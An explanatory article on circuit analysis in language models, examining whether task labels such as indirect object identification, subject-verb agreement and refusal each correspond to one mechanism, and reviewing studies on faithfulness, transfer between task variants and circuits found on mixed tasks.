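# Whether human-defined tasks correspond to units of computation in language models

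## Tasks and circuits in the study of language models

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining a language model's behavior by finding the parts of the network that produce it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. A researcher picks a kind of problem that the model solves, searches the network for a small set of parts that suffices to solve it, and tries to work out what each part contributes. Researchers usually name the circuit after the problem, as in the circuit "for" subject-verb agreement or "for" addition.

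Two human-defined tasks are indirect object identification (IOI) and refusal. IOI is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* and traced how GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, performs it. In refusal, a model declines a user's request for help with something harmful. *SafeEvo* (2026) uses the term "refusal circuit" for a sparse set of model parts that can produce refusals without the rest of the network.

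One name is a term of grammar and the other is an everyday word for a kind of conduct. Nobody arrived at either by looking inside a network, so it is an open question whether such a name picks out one thing that the model does. The model might process the prompts under one name in several unrelated ways, or with machinery it also uses for many other tasks. This matters in practice because researchers act on the circuits they find. *SafeEvo* fine-tunes only the parameters inside its refusal circuit, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) lists better mathematics, moderated refusal and edited knowledge among the hoped-for uses of circuits. If "refusal" covers several mechanisms, changing the one found with a particular set of prompts could leave the others unchanged.

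### Components, edges and circuits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers containing attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block.

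*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the parts communicate through the residual stream, a running vector of numbers that the model keeps at each position in the text. A head or block reads this vector and adds its output back in. Because outputs are added without overwriting earlier ones, the output of a head in layer 2 is still in the sum when a block in layer 9 reads it. Every part can therefore directly influence every later part, however many layers separate them.

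The model can therefore be drawn as a graph. A component is any part of the model that the analysis treats as one node, usually an attention head or an MLP block, and an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when counted this way. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran the same analysis at two levels of detail. Treating heads and blocks as nodes gave between 234 and 1,188 nodes, depending on the model, while treating single neurons inside the MLP blocks as nodes gave between 229,376 and 350,208.

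A circuit is a small subgraph of components and edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a dataset when the researcher ablates everything else. Ablating a component or edge means replacing its activity with something uninformative to see what depends on it. The crudest option is to set the activity to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on a certain average level of activity. They instead used the average activity over similar sentences, which removes what varies between sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. A third option is to use the activity from one other prompt, so that the component only takes values the model really produces.

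### From a name to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that earlier studies had followed largely by hand and whose outline has changed little since. It begins with a task, meaning a kind of problem that humans have named. In practice the task is a dataset of prompts with correct answers, because a model can't be run on a name. Wang and colleagues generated their dataset with a program that inserted random names, places and objects into 15 sentence templates. The model also has to be able to do the task, or there is no behaviour to localise. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

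Next, the researcher pairs each prompt with a corrupted version that is as similar as possible but lacks the cue for the right answer. The researcher also chooses a measure of how strongly the model favours that answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used these pairs, among others.

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "... John gave a bottle of milk to" | "... Sally gave a bottle of milk to" | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
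| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | probability of agreeing verbs minus probability of the others |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | the same with 1701 | probability of end years above 41 minus probability of the rest |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | "Brasilia, the capital of" | logit of "Albania" minus logit of "Brazil" |

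The choice of contrasting prompt affects which computation is isolated. With "Sally" in the second clause, Mary and John become about equally likely, so the contrast isolates whatever in the model depends on John being named twice. Wang and colleagues ablated with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If a name is swapped for a random one, the model's task becomes preferring the right name to a random name, which is slightly different from naming the indirect object. Two circuits "for IOI" may thus rest on different contrasts.

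Refusal has no such word to swap, so Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. For the corrupted run, they kept the harmful prompt and removed that difference from the activity as the model processed it. They measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt. The remaining steps, including the edge scoring and the final test, were the same as for the grammar tasks.

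The next step is to give each component or edge an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the answer on a given prompt. Activation patching obtains the score by experiment, replacing an edge's activity on the clean prompt with its activity on the corrupted one and recording how much the measure changes. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, does this one edge at a time, from the output back towards the input, and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), the method of Hanna and colleagues, estimates the effect of all edges at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activity by the slope of the measure, averaged over several points on the straight line between the two prompts. This takes much less computation than patching, which needs a separate run of the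 model for every edge. Averaging the slope helps avoid underrating an edge that matters but whose slope is close to zero at the clean prompt.

With a score s(e; x) for each edge e on each prompt x, the researcher averages over the n prompts of the dataset:

s(e) = (1/n) · [s(e; x₁) + s(e; x₂) + … + s(e; xₙ)]

and keeps the edges at the top. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which presented the simpler method that EAP-IG refines, sorts by absolute value, so that an edge which pushes hard against the right answer also gets in. It is part of how the model behaves, after all. How many edges to keep is a matter of convention. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tries the top 2.5%, then the top 5%, then the smallest circuit that passes a fixed mark on the final test. Under a fixed mark the sizes come out very unequal. Hanna,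 Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, needed 0.71% of the edges for subject-verb agreement, averaged over five models, and 3.00% for questions about the colours of objects on a table.

The final test is of faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit recovers. The model runs on clean prompts that played no part in the search. Edges inside the circuit carry their normal activity, and all the others carry activity from the corrupted prompts. If m stands for the measure, C for the circuit, G for the full model and ∅ for the model with everything ablated, then

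f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 4.0 logits, the fully ablated model by 0.5, and the circuit by 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit accounts for four fifths of the behaviour. The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the circuit favoured "Mary" by 4.35 logits, f would be 1.1, which suggests that the search left out edges that work against the right answer. If it favoured "Mary" by only 0.15 logits, f would be −0.1, meaning the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Researchers commonly accept a circuit once f reaches 0.8 or 0.85. Because f is an average over the test prompts, a circuit can score well and still fail on some of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes this problem in its review of earlier work.

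Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges (or components) they share divided by the number found in either. This figure can be low even when the circuits share many edges. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33, and a circuit of 25 edges contained entirely in one of 100 scores only 0.25. Overlap also depends heavily on the method used to find the circuits. Li and Subramani scored components for the same tasks with EAP-IG and with another attribution method, and the two circuits for one task overlapped at 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped at 0.56. Hanna and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that overlap should not replace faithfulness as a measure, because two circuits can share most of their parts and still differ in how well they perform the task.

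### Where the name enters

The task name determines which prompts go into the dataset, and no later step checks that grouping. The procedure then averages over the prompts as if they were all instances of the same computation, and it produces one circuit whatever they have in common. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the procedure never tests whether the model processes the examples alike, and cannot return two circuits if it does not. A dataset that mixes two mechanisms can therefore yield a single circuit that combines parts of both. The faithfulness test does little to detect this, since the held-out prompts come from the same mixture. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the assumption of a single mechanism per capability as central to this line of work and largely implicit in it.

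Conmy and colleagues, who built the procedure, explain that researchers choose clearly defined behaviours because a vague one would give them a mix of circuits, which is harder to interpret, and that they adjust the dataset until the explanation satisfies them. But a behaviour that is clearly defined in English need not be uniform inside a network. Refusal is a far wider label than IOI, which has 15 templates and is about as narrow as a label gets. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) sorts harmful requests into five categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual), selects the relevant parts of the model for each one separately, and asks whether refusal is a shared computation or a different one per category. Researchers who pooled all the requests and averaged over them would have had no reason to ask this.

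Li and Subramani avoid the averaging differently, by extracting a separate circuit for every prompt and keeping the components that appear in, for instance, at least half of the circuits. This shows how consistent the circuits are across prompts, but the method still produces one circuit per task.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A computation is what the model works out and from what information, regardless of which components do it. A mechanism is the components that carry out the computation and how they interact. Given the sentence about Mary and John, a model could arrive at "Mary" by rejecting the name that occurs twice or by taking the first name in the sentence. These are different computations, and they would give different answers if the sentence began "When John and Mary". A model could also reject the repeated name using one group of attention heads or another, which would be two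 mechanisms for the same computation.

A single task label can cover several mechanisms. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the model might reject the repeated name in some sentences and take the first name in others, in which case "the IOI circuit" would combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues looked for this by writing variants of a task's dataset that keep the relation between input and answer but change the wording, complexity or subject matter. Circuits found on one variant were often less faithful on another.

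Conversely, one mechanism can serve several tasks. Heads that copy a name from earlier in the text might also copy a colour or the contents of a box. Most of the components that a search finds for IOI would then be general-purpose, and IOI would be just one of the tasks that use them. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern at the level of heads and blocks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit.

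Several circuits can describe the same computation. Networks contain redundant routes, and when a search removes edges, small differences in the prompts can change which route it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues held a copying task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits' edges differed between frequency bands, but circuits found on rare tokens and circuits found on common ones worked largely interchangeably.

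When a researcher finds different circuits for different prompts of one task, the model may be computing different things, or the search may have found different routes through the same computation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that paraphrased templates for subject-verb agreement give circuits with little overlap in GPT-2 small, and concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. The low overlap shows that the important edges change with the template, but a count of shared edges cannot establish whether the computation changes too.

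This leaves four views of how task labels relate to computation. The first is that a well-chosen label picks out a single computation, which careful work can find. The second is that one label typically covers several computations, which the standard procedure blends together. The third is that much of this apparent variety consists of interchangeable circuits for a single computation. The fourth is that the network does not divide its work by task. Different views could be right for different labels. For example, IOI could be one computation in GPT-2 small while refusal is several in a modern chat model, or the reverse.

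## The view that a task label picks out one computation

On the simplest view, a well-chosen task name such as IOI picks out one thing that the model does. There is then a fact about how the model performs the task, which a proposed circuit can describe correctly or incorrectly. Few papers defend this view outright, and it shows more in how people write. That way of writing goes back largely to Wang and colleagues, although they used only "a circuit" for IOI in GPT-2 small in their title. Later papers mostly write of "the IOI circuit" and check new methods and models against it.

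### The algorithm for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They assigned these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes. A head takes information from the positions it attends to. Those positions depend partly on the head's query, a vector computed at the position where the head is active.

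At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads, also active at the second "John", locate the first one less directly. They find "went", which two previous token heads have already marked as the word that follows "John".

The remaining steps happen at the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend mostly to the second "John" and pass the information about the repeat into the queries of three name mover heads. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to. Because the S-inhibition heads steer it away from "John", it attends mostly to "Mary" and raises that name's logit.

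The last two classes of heads fit the three steps less well. Two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues guess that this limits the model's loss when it predicts the wrong name. Eight backup name mover heads do little copying unless the regular name movers are ablated. Ablating all three regular name movers reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by only 5%.

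The best evidence for the algorithm comes from tampering with its middle step. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about where the repeated name first stood and one about which name it was. Wang and colleagues took the output of these heads from altered sentences, in which one or both signals were wrong, and inserted it into the run on the original sentence. The result was close to

logit(Mary) − logit(John) ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

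where P is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it points to "Mary" instead. T is 1 if the name signal is the original, 0 if it carries an unrelated name, and −1 if it carries "Mary". With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" by 3.16 logits, where it had favoured "Mary" by 3.55. So these heads do carry the information that the algorithm requires at this step, and position matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

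The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference but did worse on a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, ablating the same heads in the circuit and the model should leave them performing alike. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. GPT-2 small therefore also uses components outside the circuit's 26 heads for IOI.

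### Sentences with both names repeated

If the model discards every repeated name, it should have no answer left when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, so it was still usually right. The researchers didn't run the circuit on these prompts.

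Two years later, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a transfer test, which measures whether a circuit found on one set of prompts stays faithful on another. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" to the sentence, and their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench". On TripleIO, an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John". The table gives the logit difference in favour of the right name, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind.

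| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts | Edges in that circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 110 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

The full model still favoured the right name on about 89% of the DoubleIO prompts. Oddly, the third column shows the original circuit beating the model it is supposed to explain, by a factor of 2.6 on TripleIO. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the duplicate token heads. The ablation replaces everything else with averages, so these heads get no information that "Mary" is repeated too, and the circuit always suppresses "John", the wrong answer. They call this S2 Hacking (S2 is the second mention of the subject). It is a by-product of how researchers test circuits, and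 is not part of how GPT-2 small handles the sentence.

A circuit search on the new prompts found the same 26 heads, mostly with the same functions. The DoubleIO circuit needed ten more edges, leading from the second "Mary" into the duplicate token and previous token heads, and the TripleIO circuit needed another ten from the third. Information about both repeats now reaches the S-inhibition heads, which explains why the model is less confident. It is only partly clear why the model favours "Mary". One previous token head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and both the model and the circuit do better when that name is "Mary".

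This is good evidence for the one-computation view, since the circuit could easily have failed on these prompts. The 92% and 85% overlap in edges is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and restored paths to it. The reuse of heads is better supported, because they also patched the other heads in the model and found none important enough to add. But the three-step algorithm can't be the whole computation. If GPT-2 small performs one computation on all these prompts, it is a more graded one, in which signs that a name is repeated count against that name and the order of the names matters. When only one name is repeated, this computation would amount to discarding that name.

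### From generalisation to reuse

A model's finite size is also a general reason to expect it to use a single procedure for a task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) illustrates this with parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If a model learned a different algorithm for each string length, it would fail beyond some length, because strings can be arbitrarily long and the model has a limited number of parts. A model that succeeds at every length must therefore use the same procedure for many lengths.

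Sun also argues for this view on the grounds that a model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe, and learning theory gives weaker guarantees of generalisation for models with longer descriptions. But a model with a weaker guarantee can still perform well, and the backup name movers show that a network can contain a lot of redundancy.

The parity argument correctly rules out a separate procedure for every length, but it doesn't establish the one-computation view. A model could still use a few procedures that each cover infinitely many inputs, for example one for sentences in which the repeated name comes first and another for those in which it comes second.

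To test the link between reuse and generalisation, Sun defines circuit stability. The definition starts by splitting a task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits. For each subtask, every edge e gets a number:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L measures performance on a prompt. The full list of these numbers is the "soft circuit" of the subtask, which ranks all edges and doesn't sort them into members and non-members. Sun compares two soft circuits by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the edges in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if the average correlation between pairs of subtasks exceeds ε for every way of splitting the task under consideration, with common subtasks counting for more. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α.

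Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, using numbers of one to eight digits and so 64 subtasks. With α set at 0.6 they fell into about five families:

- both numbers equally long
- lengths one digit apart
- the first number longer
- the second number longer
- a single-digit second number

Accuracy followed a similar pattern. The model did better when the longer number came first, and swapping the lengths of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20%, even though order doesn't affect a sum. But the number of families, five, depends on the threshold α. At α = 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one family, and when α is close to 1 each subtask forms its own.

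The results for true-or-false expressions are harder to interpret. Parentheses can't change the value of an expression built only from "not", "True" and "False". Yet phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, used measurably different soft circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them. Parentheses can change the value once the expressions also contain "and". The soft circuits differed here too, but accuracy didn't fall, and Sun considers this difference correct. Whether a difference between circuits counts as good or bad therefore depends on the researcher's prior knowledge of which expressions belong together. In a third study, two larger models judged whether statements about sport were plausible. Prompting them to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and the stability of their circuits across random fifths of the data.

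By this measure, "addition" does not correspond to a single circuit in Gemma-2-2B. A defender of the one-computation view can answer that Gemma-2-2B hasn't really learned to add, and that a label picks out one computation only in a model that has mastered the task. This position is reasonable and more testable than the original. The evidence for it so far is a correlation between stability and performance in a few models on a few tasks.

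### The same task in other models and languages

If a task has a natural solution, models of different sizes should arrive at it too. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed IOI through the training of the Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. Individual heads changed roles. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over the function. To test whether the algorithm also changed, they measured how much of the effect at each step passed through the classes of heads that the algorithm assigns to that step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the step that produces the answer. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, and were also high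 in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model has no duplicate token heads, while those in the larger models do. The Pythia models also rely on copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word that has already appeared. In GPT-2 small, such heads make the right answer less likely, but in Pythia they help by lowering the logit of "John", and they do so without the S-inhibition heads. Whether this is still the algorithm Wang and colleagues described depends on the level of detail. Pythia and GPT-2 small both reject the repeated name, but the classes of heads they use to do it match only in part.

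Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, translated the IOI templates into Chinese and ran both versions through BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They measured how often each head was strongly active, and these rates correlated at 0.72 between the two languages. The rates for the English task and an unrelated English task about past tense correlated at 0.48, so a fair part of the overlap comes from heads that are active whatever the task. GPT-2 small and a Chinese model with the same architecture also had similar circuits, with mostly the same classes of heads. These two models were trained separately on different text, so shared training can't explain the similarity.

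In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) compared how Gemma 2B computes subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish, as well as where. In both languages, one attention head in layer 13 signals whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction in the residual stream, and neurons in later MLP blocks respond to this signal by promoting the matching verb forms. They computed the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with a singular subject, which switched the model to plural verbs. Subtracting it on sentences with a plural subject had the opposite effect. They found corresponding heads in two other Gemma models. They report repeating the intervention in one of these, where the Spanish prediction flipped fully only for plural subjects.

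Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) ran the widest study so far, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, which covered 29 languages and five model families. They patched each attention head in turn and compared the resulting maps of important heads between languages. The maps were most alike for pairs of languages that both change the verb to fit the subject, and much less alike when only one of them does. English marks agreement only in the third person singular ("she speaks"), and its map was closer to those of the other inflecting languages in these sentences than in others. The sharing thus follows the grammatical operation more closely than the language. The label "English subject-verb agreement" is therefore slightly misleading, since many of the sentences it covers require no change of verb form. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for past tense, where a small multilingual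 model used largely the same circuit for English and Chinese, plus extra parts for the English endings that Chinese lacks.

### Selected tasks and reused parts

One objection is that researchers chose these tasks because they were likely to have tidy answers. Wang and colleagues picked IOI partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", and they filled their templates with single-token names from a list of 100. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn and warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Gidi and colleagues used one fixed prompt format and dropped the cases the model got wrong.

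Wang and colleagues compare such tasks to model organisms in biology, which researchers study to learn things that hold beyond one species. The later work also answers part of the objection, because it found much the same circuit in DoubleIO sentences and Chinese translations, which lie outside the original templates. The circuit is therefore probably not an artefact of 15 English sentence frames. This is little evidence about tasks that nobody has selected for tidiness, and almost all the tasks in this literature are narrow ones with a one-word answer. Even IOI may be less uniform than the averages suggest. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt separately and found that the circuits in GPT-2 small cluster by the order of the names.

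The other objection is harder to answer. Most of this evidence shows that the same components matter in two settings, but a component can do different things in each. Induction heads, which are part of the IOI circuit, are an example. Researchers first identified them by their role in continuing repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, these heads raise the logit of B when A appears again. In IOI, the same heads help locate the first "John", and predicting "went", the word that followed it, would be wrong. Comparing only which heads are important would miss this difference. Franco and colleagues report that the signals passing between shared components in multilingual IOI are often specific to one language.

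The reply holds only if the components do the same thing in both settings. Gidi and colleagues compared where shared heads direct their attention and found a similarity of about 0.93 across languages. But they divided each prompt into only three parts (the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else), and most of the attention falls on the third, so a high similarity is easy to get. The Spanish experiment of Ferrando and Costa-jussà is much stronger evidence. If the model represented the number of a Spanish subject differently, a direction computed from English sentences would not be expected to flip the number of the Spanish verb. So far this kind of evidence covers one variable, in two related languages and one family of models.

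## The view that one task label covers several computations

Many of these results would look much the same if the model did a task in two or three different ways. Rai and colleagues tested whether a single faithful circuit can hide such differences, and whether ordinary task names each cover several methods.

### How averaging hides a mixture

Suppose a dataset contains 100 prompts in group A and 100 in group B. On every prompt, the full model favours the right answer by 3.0 logits and the fully ablated model by 0. Of those 3.0 logits, 2.7 depend on edge a in group A and on edge b in group B. The remaining 0.3 come from many minor edges in both groups.

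| | Score of edge a | Score of edge b |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt in group A | 2.7 | 0 |
| Each prompt in group B | 0 | 2.7 |
| Average over the dataset | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Both edges have a far larger average effect than any minor edge, so the search keeps both. The resulting circuit recovers 2.7 of the 3.0 logits on every prompt, a faithfulness of 0.9. A researcher would probably conclude that the model uses edges a and b together to do the task, although no prompt depends on both. A circuit found on group A alone would contain only edge a, with a faithfulness of 0.9 on group A and 0 on group B.

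Suppose instead that edges a and b each contribute 1.35 logits on every prompt. The averages, the circuit and its faithfulness stay the same, so the procedure can't distinguish one mechanism with two edges from two mechanisms with one edge each. The scores for individual prompts would show the difference, but the procedure keeps only their averages.

Groups of unequal size cause a different problem. If only 20 of the 200 prompts belong to group B, a circuit consisting of edge a alone has a faithfulness of 0.9 on 180 prompts and 0 on the other 20, or 0.81 overall. Because this passes the usual threshold of 0.8, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would stop there and leave out edge b.

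### Arithmetic mixed with entity binding

Rai and colleagues tried this on real models by deliberately mixing tasks. One mixture combined addition ("10 + 50 =") with entity binding, which means tracking which object is in which container. An entity-binding prompt might put medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the", to which the right answer is "medicine". They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters, using 600 addition prompts, then 600 entity-binding prompts, then 300 of each, and kept the top 5% of edges each time. The table gives the faithfulness of the three circuits on 200 new prompts of each task.

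| Circuit found on | Arithmetic | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, so the researchers think the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So it mostly combines parts of the two, with little sign of a third mechanism that handles both tasks.

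These percentages also explain how two mechanisms fit into a circuit of the same size. The mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges but is just as faithful on arithmetic, so more than half of the arithmetic circuit was dispensable. A budget of 5% of the edges is much more than addition requires, and the search on mixed prompts filled the rest with edges for entity binding.

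With EAP-IG, the result held in all ten combinations of model and task pair, and every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. The clearest case was in GPT-2 small, where Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion, the task of continuing a list of names that has appeared before. The sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Even when IOI made up only 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as the dedicated IOI circuit. Ablating each edge directly, instead of estimating its effect from slopes, gave the same pattern on this pair.

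With EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG refines, the effect appeared in seven of nine pairs. One of the two exceptions was arithmetic with entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for arithmetic alone. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a search can merge mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score, not that it always will.

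The experiment shows that researchers could overlook a mixture of computations, but it doesn't show that ordinary task names cover such mixtures, because nobody would give addition and entity binding a single name.

### Variants of a single task

To find out whether they do, the same researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks. An IOI sentence might mention three people, or call them "Person X" and "Person Y". An entity-binding prompt might list up to eight boxes, or ask about a different position in the list. They paired up only variants that differ in one respect, found a circuit for each, and ran each circuit on the other variant's prompts. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, they calculated

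shortfall = f(circuit of j on prompts of j) − f(circuit of i on prompts of j)

Both terms use the same test prompts, so the comparison measures how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the variant's own. The transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than chance would explain. The estimate of chance variation comes from repeatedly resampling the test prompts and recording how much the faithfulness of an unchanged circuit varied. The table counts pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model similar in size to Llama.

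| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions, but entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In sequence completion, all nine pairs transfer both ways, even though the three variants differ in how far back the model must look to tell which list is repeating. Making a task harder doesn't necessarily change the mechanism, and "sequence completion" may name a single mechanism, at least across these three variants.

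The criterion also counts some very small differences as failures. Two of the five arithmetic pairs are one-way, yet every arithmetic circuit recovered at least 0.90 of the model's behaviour on every variant in the test. The estimate of chance accounts for random variation in the choice of test prompts but not in the circuit search. When Rai and colleagues searched twice on the same variant, using a different half of the prompts each time, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58. This variation could explain some of the apparent failures.

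The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three come from changing names to letters in IOI, which breaks transfer in both directions in every model. A fourth, in Llama, compares three-person sentences with two-person sentences that have an extra remark in the middle. The last three involve the final position in an eight-item entity-binding list.

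Some of the failures in these seven pairs are slight. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth position recovered 0.92 of the model's behaviour on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the fourth position's own circuit. Both borrowed circuits fall below the conventional threshold of 0.8 in only four of the seven pairs: names against letters in all three models, and the first position against the last in Llama.

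The letter sentences differ from the ordinary ones in more than their names. They end with "gave a drink to Person", and by then "Person" has occurred three times with a letter after it. Induction heads can use that pattern, which ordinary IOI sentences lack. The model may well use a different mechanism here, but the cause could be the repeated word rather than the unusual names.

### What one-way transfer can mean

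In 86 of the 136 pairs, one circuit works on both variants and the other works only on its own. Rai and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, much as a procedure for adding three numbers includes one for adding two. Or the mechanisms may be distinct but share enough parts for one circuit to work on the other's prompts. Only the first explanation is compatible with a single computation, part of which is enough for the easier variant. The transfer scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

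One circuit search may also simply have gone better than the other. In answer-first IOI sentences ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), the correct name comes first, and in answer-second sentences ("When John and Mary ...") it comes second. Rai and colleagues also used passive sentences, which end "John was given a drink by". In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on passive sentences recovered 0.52 of the model's behaviour on passive sentences and 0.72 on answer-second ones. The circuit found on answer-second sentences recovered 0.85 on both. This meets the criterion for one-way transfer, but the passive circuit is probably just a poor one, since it did worse on the sentences it was found on than on the answer-second ones.

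Every entity-binding prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and then asks about one box. The positions differ only in which box that is. The table shows faithfulness in Qwen.

| Position asked about | Circuit for position 1 | Circuit for position 8 | That position's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
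| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

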